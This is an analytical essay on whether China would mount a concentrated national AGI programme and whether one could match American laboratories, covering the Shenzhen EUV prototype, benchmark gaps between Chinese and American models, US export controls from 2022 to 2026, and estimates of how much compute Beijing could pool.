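China's chip effort looks much more like its atomic bomb programme. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. These machines use very short-wavelength light to print the finest circuits on chips, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them.

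Former ASML engineers completed the prototype in early 2025. It filled nearly an entire factory floor and could generate the light, but it had not produced a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019.

By the four tests for a national programme, this project comes closer than anything China has done in AI. It has a clear aim of making advanced chips on entirely Chinese machines. State media say Ding Xuexiang, the head of the Central Science and Technology Commission, runs the wider chip strategy. Huawei coordinates companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers between them, but the project's budget is unknown.

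The account depends on anonymous sources, and the Chinese authorities did not comment. But public records support parts of it. A former ASML head of light-source technology now leads a team at a state institute in Shanghai that filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months.

Given this secrecy, the lack of a visible AGI programme is weak evidence that none exists. China began an aggressive drive to recruit chip experts from abroad in 2019, but outsiders learned of the prototype only six years later. Some recruits worked under false names, even among former colleagues. An AGI project could hide its staff in the same way, though its chips would be harder to hide.

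China is further along with a less advanced type of chipmaking machine. In July 2026, Potkin reported in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* that a state-owned Shanghai company called Aishengna had begun making deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. It reportedly planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The machines still needed testing and were far from matching ASML's.

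Two state-owned shareholders set up Aishengna in August 2023, ten months after the main American export controls, with registered capital of 7 billion yuan. According to Potkin's source, it has absorbed teams from two lithography developers. This is evidence that Beijing will combine separate teams when it cares enough about the result, as forecasters who expect a Chinese AGI programme imagine it doing with AI companies.

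### Concentrated projects and broad programmes

China built the nuclear bomb and the EUV machine by concentrating people under central direction. The 863 Programme, the 2017 plan and the AI+ plan instead spread money and incentives across many fields and institutions. All of China's national responses to advances in AI have so far taken this broader approach.

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how much this record is worth. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that something will happen on the next occasion, after it has happened k times in n occasions, as

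(k + 1) / (n + 2)

If AlphaGo, ChatGPT and the models of 2025–2026 count as three occasions and none led to a concentrated Chinese AI project, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 20 percent chance that the next American advance will. With only three cases, this estimate depends mostly on the rule's starting assumption that all possible rates of response are equally likely. The rule also treats the next advance as similar to the earlier ones, but an AI system that threatened China's nuclear deterrent would have little in common with AlphaGo.

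Whether an effort is concentrated or broad may depend mainly on how well officials can define the target. Other countries had already built atomic bombs, and ASML already sells EUV machines. Jeff Koch, an analyst at SemiAnalysis and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that this was an advantage for China because "they aren't starting from zero". Discussing the 863 Programme in 1986, Zhao Ziyang said that everyone could concentrate on the two bombs under Mao, but that nobody could now know exactly which technologies would serve the economy best. He therefore wanted specialists from different fields to work across institutions.

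AGI in 2026 is closer to the second situation, because nobody has shown which method will produce it. If an American company built it and outsiders could see roughly how, AGI would become a much better target for a concentrated project. China's broad response to earlier AI advances would then be a poor guide to how it would respond to AGI.

### Plans that were already in preparation

Several of these policies began before the events said to have prompted them. The State Council named AI a priority in its "Internet Plus" policy of July 2015, eight months before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Officials issued a three-year plan for the AI industry in May 2016, two months after the match, which was probably too soon for the match to have influenced it much. Premier Li Qiang announced an AI+ initiative in March 2024, ten months before the release of DeepSeek's R1.

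Zhipu and MiniMax existed before ChatGPT, and Chinese laboratories had been training large language models since at least 2021. But Liang founded DeepSeek in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot the same year. American progress probably did more to create these two companies than to create any state programme.

China's chip effort also predates the October 2022 controls. Its national chip fund dates from 2014. Washington started pressing the Dutch to block EUV sales in 2018 and restricted Huawei's access to American technology in 2019, the year China began its recruitment drive. Xi's commission approved the guidelines for the new whole-nation system a month before the 2022 controls. Earlier American restrictions therefore explain the EUV project better, although the later ones gave Beijing another reason to continue.

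An American advance could have hastened or enlarged a Chinese policy that was already in preparation. Measuring that effect would require knowing what Beijing would have done without the advance, and the internal papers that might show this are mostly secret.

Official histories may also exaggerate the foreign trigger. Kulacki and Lewis caution that political authorities vet Chinese accounts of the space programme and influence their content. The familiar story of the 863 Programme, in which patriotic scientists recognise a foreign threat and a wise leader acts within two days, is flattering to the Party. It also omits three years of work by a premier whom the Party later disgraced.

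### American advances that brought no crash programme

China did not try to match every American advance quickly, so a list of Chinese programmes and the American advances that triggered them overstates how often such advances prompted a Chinese response. The United States launched Telstar, an active communications satellite, in 1962, and China launched its first in 1984. American astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969, but China did not send a person into orbit until 2003.

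Poverty and political turmoil explain much of this delay, so it doesn't show that the leaders were indifferent. But they could also be satisfied without coming first. Chinese space scientists told Kulacki and Lewis that their aim was "a place for one's mat", or roughly a seat at the table. China was the fifth country to launch a satellite, after the Soviet Union, the United States, France and Japan, and it usually looked to the Americans for technical direction.

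OpenAI's GPT-3 showed in 2020 how much language models improved with size. Chinese laboratories built their own large models over the next two years, but the Politburo did not promote general AI until ChatGPT had become a worldwide success. The decision to withhold Mythos Preview in April 2026 could have alarmed Beijing more than any chatbot, but no visible state project followed, and a private company, Zhipu, reportedly caught up in cyber capability.

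Beijing responded differently to GPT-3 and ChatGPT even though they used closely related technology, which suggests that its response depends on public attention and commercial success as well as technical progress. An American breakthrough inside a laboratory might therefore provoke less reaction than a weaker system that everyone could use.

### Denial and demonstration

Beijing seems to mobilise more when it is denied a technology than when it sees that the technology works. China's nuclear bomb project became most concentrated after the Soviet Union withdrew its help, and its secret project to build EUV lithography machines followed American pressure to keep such machines out of China. Demonstrations such as AlphaGo and ChatGPT, by contrast, led to plans, statements and private investment.

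The two most recent five-year plans support this conclusion if read carefully. Paul Triolo notes in the DigiChina forum that officials wrote the earlier plan before both generative AI and Washington's broad chip controls. The later plan puts much more emphasis on breaking bottlenecks, but either event could explain the change. The drafters of the later plan knew about both, so comparing its treatment of chips and general AI avoids this problem. They called for "extraordinary measures" on chips and a few other technologies that China has to import, while on general AI they called only for exploring paths to it.

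An article in *Study Times* explained that "extraordinary measures" meant new policy tools and ways of organising work. According to Trivium China, the article cited America's CHIPS and Science Act and "Project Genesis" as examples of governments using unconventional means to compete. Chinese officials can thus treat American industrial policy as a precedent as well as a threat.

Denial would have more effect than a demonstration because a demonstration leaves China cheaper choices, such as buying the product or copying it. A Chinese chipmaker that could buy ASML's best machines had little reason to pay for a worse domestic one. Once it could not buy them, the state had to fund a substitute or accept permanent weakness.

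Private developers also seem to respond when the United States restricts access to its technology. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted how often developers copied, or "forked", open language-model projects on the software platform GitHub. Around major American policy events, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per China-associated project and by 0.012 per US-associated project. The difference was largest around export controls on advanced computing. After the 2022 export controls, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that save computing power.

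These results show an association, which other events could partly explain. For example, ChatGPT came out less than eight weeks after the October 2022 controls and would have increased interest in language models even without them. Jin and colleagues note that both governments had supported open-source AI before the controls became stricter. Their findings are stronger evidence that restrictions change what developers work on than that restrictions make Beijing take control.

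Denying China technology does not always prompt a large effort, however. When Chinese scientists visited Moscow in October 1958, the Soviets refused to show them the satellite institute or launch site and advised them to forget about satellites. China responded with a new institute in Shanghai and small research rockets, because it could not yet do much more. Its later successes also depended on what it had learned before it lost access to foreign technology. Qian Xuesen, who led much of the early missile work, had worked on American rockets, and the EUV team relies on ASML veterans and parts from older ASML machines.

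Beijing responded to American chip controls with a project to make chips and chipmaking machines. It started no similar project for AI models, even though OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in China and blocked Chinese developers from its programming interface in July 2024. This is probably because private Chinese companies could build substitutes for American models, whereas no Chinese company could build an EUV lithography machine alone. If that is right, the state would be much more likely to intervene in AI if those companies could no longer keep up.

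## Whether a Chinese national effort could match American laboratories

A national AGI programme would take its chips, researchers and methods from China's private developers, so it would begin about as far behind the American laboratories as those developers are. In late 2026 the developers' best released models trailed the American ones by roughly six to nine months.

### The gap between released models

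Two indexes combine results from many tests into one score for each model. For its Capabilities Index, Epoch AI estimates how hard each test is, then finds the ability level that best explains a model's results on all of them. The testing company Artificial Analysis picks a fixed set of tests and decides how much each counts.

Every model at the top of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. Epoch finds that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) puts Epoch's figure at six to seven months in November 2026. Ahmed also reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. A month earlier, the top American model had 58 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 46, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence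 Index v5 基准上线* (2026), so the American lead had grown from 12 points to 18.

Government evaluators get similar results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI 2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that Zhipu's June model was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, six months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) concluded in July that both Chinese models matched closed models from four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. It had estimated a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025.

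The evaluators disagree about how the gap between Chinese and American models is changing. In spring 2026 CAISI found that it was widening while Artificial Analysis showed it holding steady, as The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out. UK AISI then found that the gap was narrowing, but in the autumn it widened again in the Artificial Analysis scores. Over a few months, the trend depends heavily on which country last released a strong model.

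### Why estimates in months differ

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and commentators could soon describe it as either ahead of American models or most of a year behind them.

| Comparison | Kimi K3's position |
|---|---|
| Front-end coding, which users judge | First, ahead of every American model tested |
| Artificial Analysis index, looking back | 1.2 to 1.6 months behind |
| Epoch index, looking back | 4.4 to 5.3 months behind |
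| Epoch index, looking forward | About 9 to 11 months behind |
| Hardest FrontierMath problems | About 39 percent correct, against nearly 90 percent for some American models |

The coding and mathematics results come from The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. The commentator scaling01 (2026) calculated the figures in months in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and worked out Kimi K3's Epoch score from preliminary results.

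The gap between Chinese and American models can be measured by looking back to when American models passed Kimi K3's level, or by forecasting when a Chinese model will reach the best American level, here that of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The forward-looking gap is longer when the leader has recently made a large jump. It matters more to a government planning a programme, but is less certain because it is a forecast.

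Converting points into months causes a similar problem. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models in early 2026 trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. But Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take

8 / 14 × 12 = 6.9 months

Both answers can be right, because capabilities at the frontier advance in jumps and a model can be many points behind a leader released only recently.

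The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent on one of CAISI's mathematics tests and Mythos Preview scored 99.5, which leaves almost no room for a gap to show. On a software test that CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and Mythos Preview scored 80.1. These results are a good reason to distrust the finding in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) that the distance between top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". Caixin Global (2026) gives Stanford's figure for that distance as 2.7 percent, but a small difference in scores can still mean many months of work.

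Developers can train models to do well on public tests. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October 2026, it gave 60 percent of the weight to tests that were private or had hidden answers. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12, though the new tests were also harder. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that tuning models to benchmarks is standard practice across the industry, not just in China. It also predicts that the GLM-5.3 model will be good at a narrower range of tasks than the American flagships.

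Cyberattack tests are closer to what a security official would worry about. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes 41 tasks in which models tried to exploit flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The strongest American models gained full control in 20 of them on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. But it completed the attack once in ten attempts and got further than GLM-5.2 had a month earlier. If the September claim that a Zhipu model had matched Mythos Preview at building exploits is correct, progress after this assessment was very fast.

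### Models that outsiders have not tested

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, but developers use their best systems internally first. Let g be the gap in months between released models, u the time American laboratories hold a model before release, and c the time Chinese laboratories do. The gap between the systems they actually have is

g + u − c

If Chinese laboratories release models 6.5 months after comparable American ones, and American laboratories hold models for three months before release while Chinese laboratories hold them for one, the real gap is 8.5 months. These holding times are illustrative, but Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01 thinks more thorough American safety testing could add about a month to the gap. If Chinese laboratories started holding back their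 best models, as a secret national programme presumably would, the real gap could instead be smaller than the gap between releases.

### Why China is short of AI chips

An AI chip needs an advanced processor, high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory that feed the processor data quickly) and a way to package the two closely together. According to TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry*, a market-research summary, China still has severely limited access to all three. The scarcest of the three limits output, so if Chinese factories could make a million processors but had memory for only 400,000, they could finish only 400,000 chips.

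The processors are hard to make because China cannot buy EUV machines. The US-China Commission explains in a glossary that the older DUV machines use different light sources and optics, so neither type can be converted into the other. A factory with only DUV machines can still print fine circuits by exposing each layer several times, but this is slower and ruins more chips.

The quality of Chinese hardware and software is a separate problem. In June 2025 RAND reported that developers had trained fewer than ten models on Huawei hardware, and that Chinese alternatives to Nvidia's software were still immature. There has been some progress since. *GLM-5*, a Hugging Face blog post, says that Zhipu's model runs on domestic hardware. If that is right, Chinese chips can support a strong model, though this doesn't show that China has enough of them.

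Chinese companies fill part of the shortage with foreign chips. RAND lists their sources as stockpiles, smuggling, and data centres in countries from Mexico to Malaysia. Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips, but Nvidia's best servers resold in China at very high prices, which suggests that smugglers were bringing in far fewer than buyers wanted.

Renting American AI chips abroad was easier and, until recently, apparently legal. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips after Washington stopped sales to China. Data centres there supplied computing power to Chinese companies that could not buy the chips.

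### Export controls from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, has repeatedly had to close gaps in its own rules.

| Date | Main change | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on the best AI chips and on chipmaking machines | Nvidia's H800, a chip it designed to stay within the limits |
| October 2023 | A stricter test of chip performance, more machines, and checks on sales through other countries | Renting chips abroad |
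| December 2024 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory | Memory inside chips that Nvidia could still sell |
| April 2025 | Licences for Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip for China | Washington allowed H20 sales again within months, and later sales of the better H200 |
| November 2026 | Licences for large-scale remote access | Small rentals and some commercial uses |

Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains the 2023 change. The original rule restricted chips partly on how fast they exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia could comply by slowing that connection, as it did with the H800. BIS replaced this criterion with one based on computing performance relative to the chip's size. Jin and colleagues note that DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s, so the gap in the first rule helped produce the Chinese models that most alarmed Washington.

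BIS also tried to limit the use of Chinese chips, warning in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere "risks violating" American rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). In the same guidance, BIS called training models for Chinese companies in foreign data centres a warning sign of possible military use, but did not ban it outright.

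The November 2026 rule goes much further. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers data centres that train models to supply to Chinese companies. Operators with existing Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

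The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A single H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so 750 of them running at 40 percent of that speed do about 3 × 10¹⁷. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot needed 4.2 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2 Thinking, its best model of late 2025, and speculatively puts the figure for GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10²⁵. A Chinese company that rented just under the limit could therefore repeat Kimi K2 Thinking's training in about five months, but repeating GPT-5's would take about seven years.

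The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what people see on shopping and social media sites, so a Chinese company could rent a large cluster for recommendations and then use some of it for other work. The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS now says that its 2023 rule already banned this kind of renting, but WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the agency had previously advised that computing services fell outside its rules. BIS had also supported a bill to give it the authority it now claims.

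So far, export controls seem to have limited the size of Chinese training runs more than the quality of the resulting models. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for 2025 models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu are mostly around 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, while its speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, is 5 × 10²⁶. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking came out four months after Grok 4 and scored 145.1 on Epoch's index, against Grok 4's 147.4, with less than 1 percent of the training compute. A large advantage in compute has thus sometimes produced only a small lead, partly because followers can copy methods and distil American models, though xAI may also have used its compute badly.

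### Electricity and researchers

Qian argues that China is short of advanced chips and memory rather than power, so electricity would not hold a national programme back much. Half a million H100s would need about 350 megawatts, excluding cooling, which is a third of the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Researchers are harder to replace than electricity. In the study Qian cites, 87 of 100 Chinese-origin researchers stayed at American institutions from 2019 to 2025, so about 2 percent of the group left each year. If the 100 were a random sample, the true share that stayed would probably be between 79 and 92 percent. Researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7 percent of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025, so a large return to China would hurt American laboratories as well as help Chinese ones.

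A national programme could recruit researchers with high salaries and appeals to patriotism, as China did for its chipmaking project, but it would have more trouble offering them the chance to test many ideas. Qian argues that the shortage of compute already makes Chinese laboratories less attractive because it leaves researchers less freedom to experiment. Secrecy would probably deter more researchers, since people in a classified project cannot publish or easily change employers.

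Chinese laboratories already have enough skilled people to stay within a year of the frontier. Merging the laboratories would produce one large staff but add few experts.

### How much compute China could pool

The exact comparison would require counts of usable chips that neither country's companies publish in full. Spending is a rough substitute. On Rhodium Group's estimates for 2026, China spent about 17 percent as much as the United States. The compute of a national programme, as a share of the largest American laboratory's, would be about

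r × p × f × s / a

Here r is Chinese spending divided by American spending, and p is the useful compute China gets per dollar divided by what the United States gets. The state takes a fraction f of the national total, and s is the fraction of that share that stays useful when different chips at different sites work together. The largest American laboratory uses a share a of all American AI compute.

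Only r comes from published estimates. The other values in the table are assumptions, and the last two rows are deliberately generous to China.

| Case | r | p | f | s | a | Programme's compute compared with the largest American laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited pooling | 0.17 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 6% |
| Serious national effort | 0.17 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 10% |
| Almost everything | 0.17 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 24% |
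| Serious effort, favourable assumptions | 0.17 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 45% |
| Almost everything, favourable assumptions | 0.17 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 110% |

China matches the largest American laboratory only if the state takes nearly all the country's compute and every uncertain estimate turns out in China's favour. The second case is probably the most realistic, and in it the programme has about a tenth of the laboratory's compute. American laboratories use much of their compute to serve customers, which the table does not account for, while a state programme could use all of its own for research. If the largest American laboratory used half its compute for customers, the programme would have about a fifth as much research compute as the laboratory.

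Taking a third of China's compute would also disrupt the work that already depends on it. The large internet companies have no advanced chips to spare, so they would have to cut services, research or sales of access to their models. The government would also be taking chips from the factories and hospitals that its AI+ plan is meant to help. The state could take over idle local data centres without much disruption, but their weaker chips would add little computing power.

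The useful fraction, s, is below 1 because in a large training run thousands of chips work on the same model and constantly exchange results. Faster chips have to wait for slower ones, and distant sites wait for data to travel between them. Engineers must also make software for Huawei's chips work with software for Nvidia's. Distance matters less in post-training, where many copies of a model can attempt problems separately and send back their answers. Because American laboratories use a growing share of their compute for post-training, China's scattered data centres may be more useful to a programme than they would have been in 2023.

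Matching one training run is much easier than matching a laboratory. Epoch speculatively estimates that a run the size of Grok 4's would need about 160,000 H100s for 90 days at 40 percent of their full speed. If a Chinese programme's chips were half as fast and ran at 25 percent of full speed, it would need about 510,000. ChinaTalk's sceptic says that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024 alone. Beijing could therefore probably repeat the largest known American run of mid-2025 if it were willing to interrupt much other work. But laboratories also need compute for the many smaller experiments they use to decide what to train, and the American laboratories have had more than a year since then to advance.

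### What central direction would add and what it would cost

A single programme would reduce duplication. Several Chinese companies now train similar models, each with too few chips, and a state director could combine their hardware and let their researchers tell each other which experiments failed. The gain would be largest if some methods work only at a scale that no Chinese company can reach alone.

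A merger would also mean fewer independent attempts. Suppose five laboratories are trying different methods, and each has a 20 percent chance of finding one that reaches the frontier. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67 percent

A merged laboratory would need more than a 67 percent chance of success to improve on five separate ones. Five times as much compute might give it that chance if everyone already knew the right method and lacked only chips, but probably not if the method were still unknown. The five laboratories' combined chance of success is probably below 67 percent, because they learn from one another's published work and often make related mistakes.

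Officials would also have to choose a method, although leading Chinese scientists disagree about the best route to AGI. A company that chooses badly loses money and staff to its rivals, but a national programme might continue with a bad method for years because its leaders had promised results to the Party. Even a one-year delay in dropping it would be longer than China's current lag behind the United States.

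A state programme could protect its discoveries better than companies that publish theirs, but it would give up some outside help. Jin and colleagues find that other people's adapted versions of Chinese open-weight models repeatedly match or beat the originals of the same size. This advantage shrinks as models get larger, so a secret programme at the frontier might not lose much.

A Chinese national effort would also have steadier funding. Private investors can leave when share prices fall, as they did in late 2026, while the state can keep paying for decades. This advantage would matter more if funding limited progress more than the supply of chips did.

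Long-term state investment in chips has had real but limited success. The national chip fund backed SMIC, which was making 7-nanometre processors for Huawei's phones by 2023 without EUV machines, and YMTC, whose memory chips were good enough in 2022 for Apple to consider buying them.

There were also expensive failures. Tsinghua Unigroup, then YMTC's parent company, borrowed heavily to expand, defaulted on its bonds in 2020 and had to restructure. In 2022 the Party's anti-corruption agency began investigating the head of the national chip fund and several others connected with it. HSMC, a chipmaker backed by a district government in Wuhan rather than by the national fund, announced a project worth more than 100 billion yuan and collapsed without producing a chip. After more than a decade of support, China is still short of advanced processors and high-bandwidth memory.

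This record suggests that state money can help Chinese companies catch up on products that already exist, if the government is willing to wait and accept losses. It is less encouraging for AGI, where the target is unclear and the leader is still moving quickly. The funds also bought stakes in several companies, so the others continued when one failed, a protection that a national effort built around a single AGI laboratory would not have.

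Private competition has already produced some of what people expect from a national effort. Moonshot built Kimi K3 without the state combining China's laboratories. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and scaling01 calls it by far the largest open-weight model. A national programme that disrupted such companies for a year while it moved their staff and chips could easily fall further behind before it began to catch up.

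### What would change the answer

Better domestic chips would make the largest difference. Under the assumptions for a serious national effort, China would have to spend about 1.7 times as much as the United States to match the largest American laboratory. If its chips and networks improved until p and s were both 0.9, it would need to spend only about three-quarters as much. Solving the problems with memory and manufacturing would therefore help more than extra money alone. People close to China's EUV project expect working chips around 2030, so the chip gap will probably last for most of the current five-year plan.

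Looser American controls could help China sooner, because a large supply of Nvidia chips would raise both the amount and the quality of its compute. However, Beijing has limited such imports to protect its own chipmakers. Strict enforcement of the remote-access rule would have the opposite effect on China's compute, particularly in 2027, when existing customers start to lose capacity.

If AI systems begin to do most AI research, compute will partly replace human researchers. A programme with a tenth of its rival's compute could then run about a tenth as many automated researchers of the same kind, and its models would probably be weaker too. The disadvantage depends on how much each extra automated researcher adds. With a tenth of American compute, China would move at a tenth of the American speed if the rate of progress were proportional to compute, or about a third if it were proportional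 to the square root of compute. In both cases the gap would widen unless Chinese developers could keep copying American results.

A new method that needed much less compute would help China more than the United States if Chinese researchers found it first or could copy it quickly. The small training runs behind China's 2025 models show that such savings are possible. But American laboratories can apply the same savings to many more chips, so the method would close the gap only if extra compute stopped bringing much improvement.

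An American slowdown would also give a Chinese programme time. Dario Amodei argues, in an essay Qian quotes, that if the United States slowed down by more than its lead, Chinese projects would "pull ahead". This assumes that they could keep up their speed with fewer new American models to copy. If much of their progress comes from following American work, they would slow down as they approached the frontier, and the Americans might stay ahead even if they paused for somewhat longer than their lead.

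A national programme could also aim to match American laboratories in particular areas rather than overall. Kimi K3 was already ahead in one kind of coding while far behind in difficult mathematics, so China's abilities advance unevenly. If Beijing put its best chips and people into cyberattack or military planning, it might match the Americans there while remaining well behind in general ability. Such a programme would need far less compute than a race to AGI and might still affect the balance of power.
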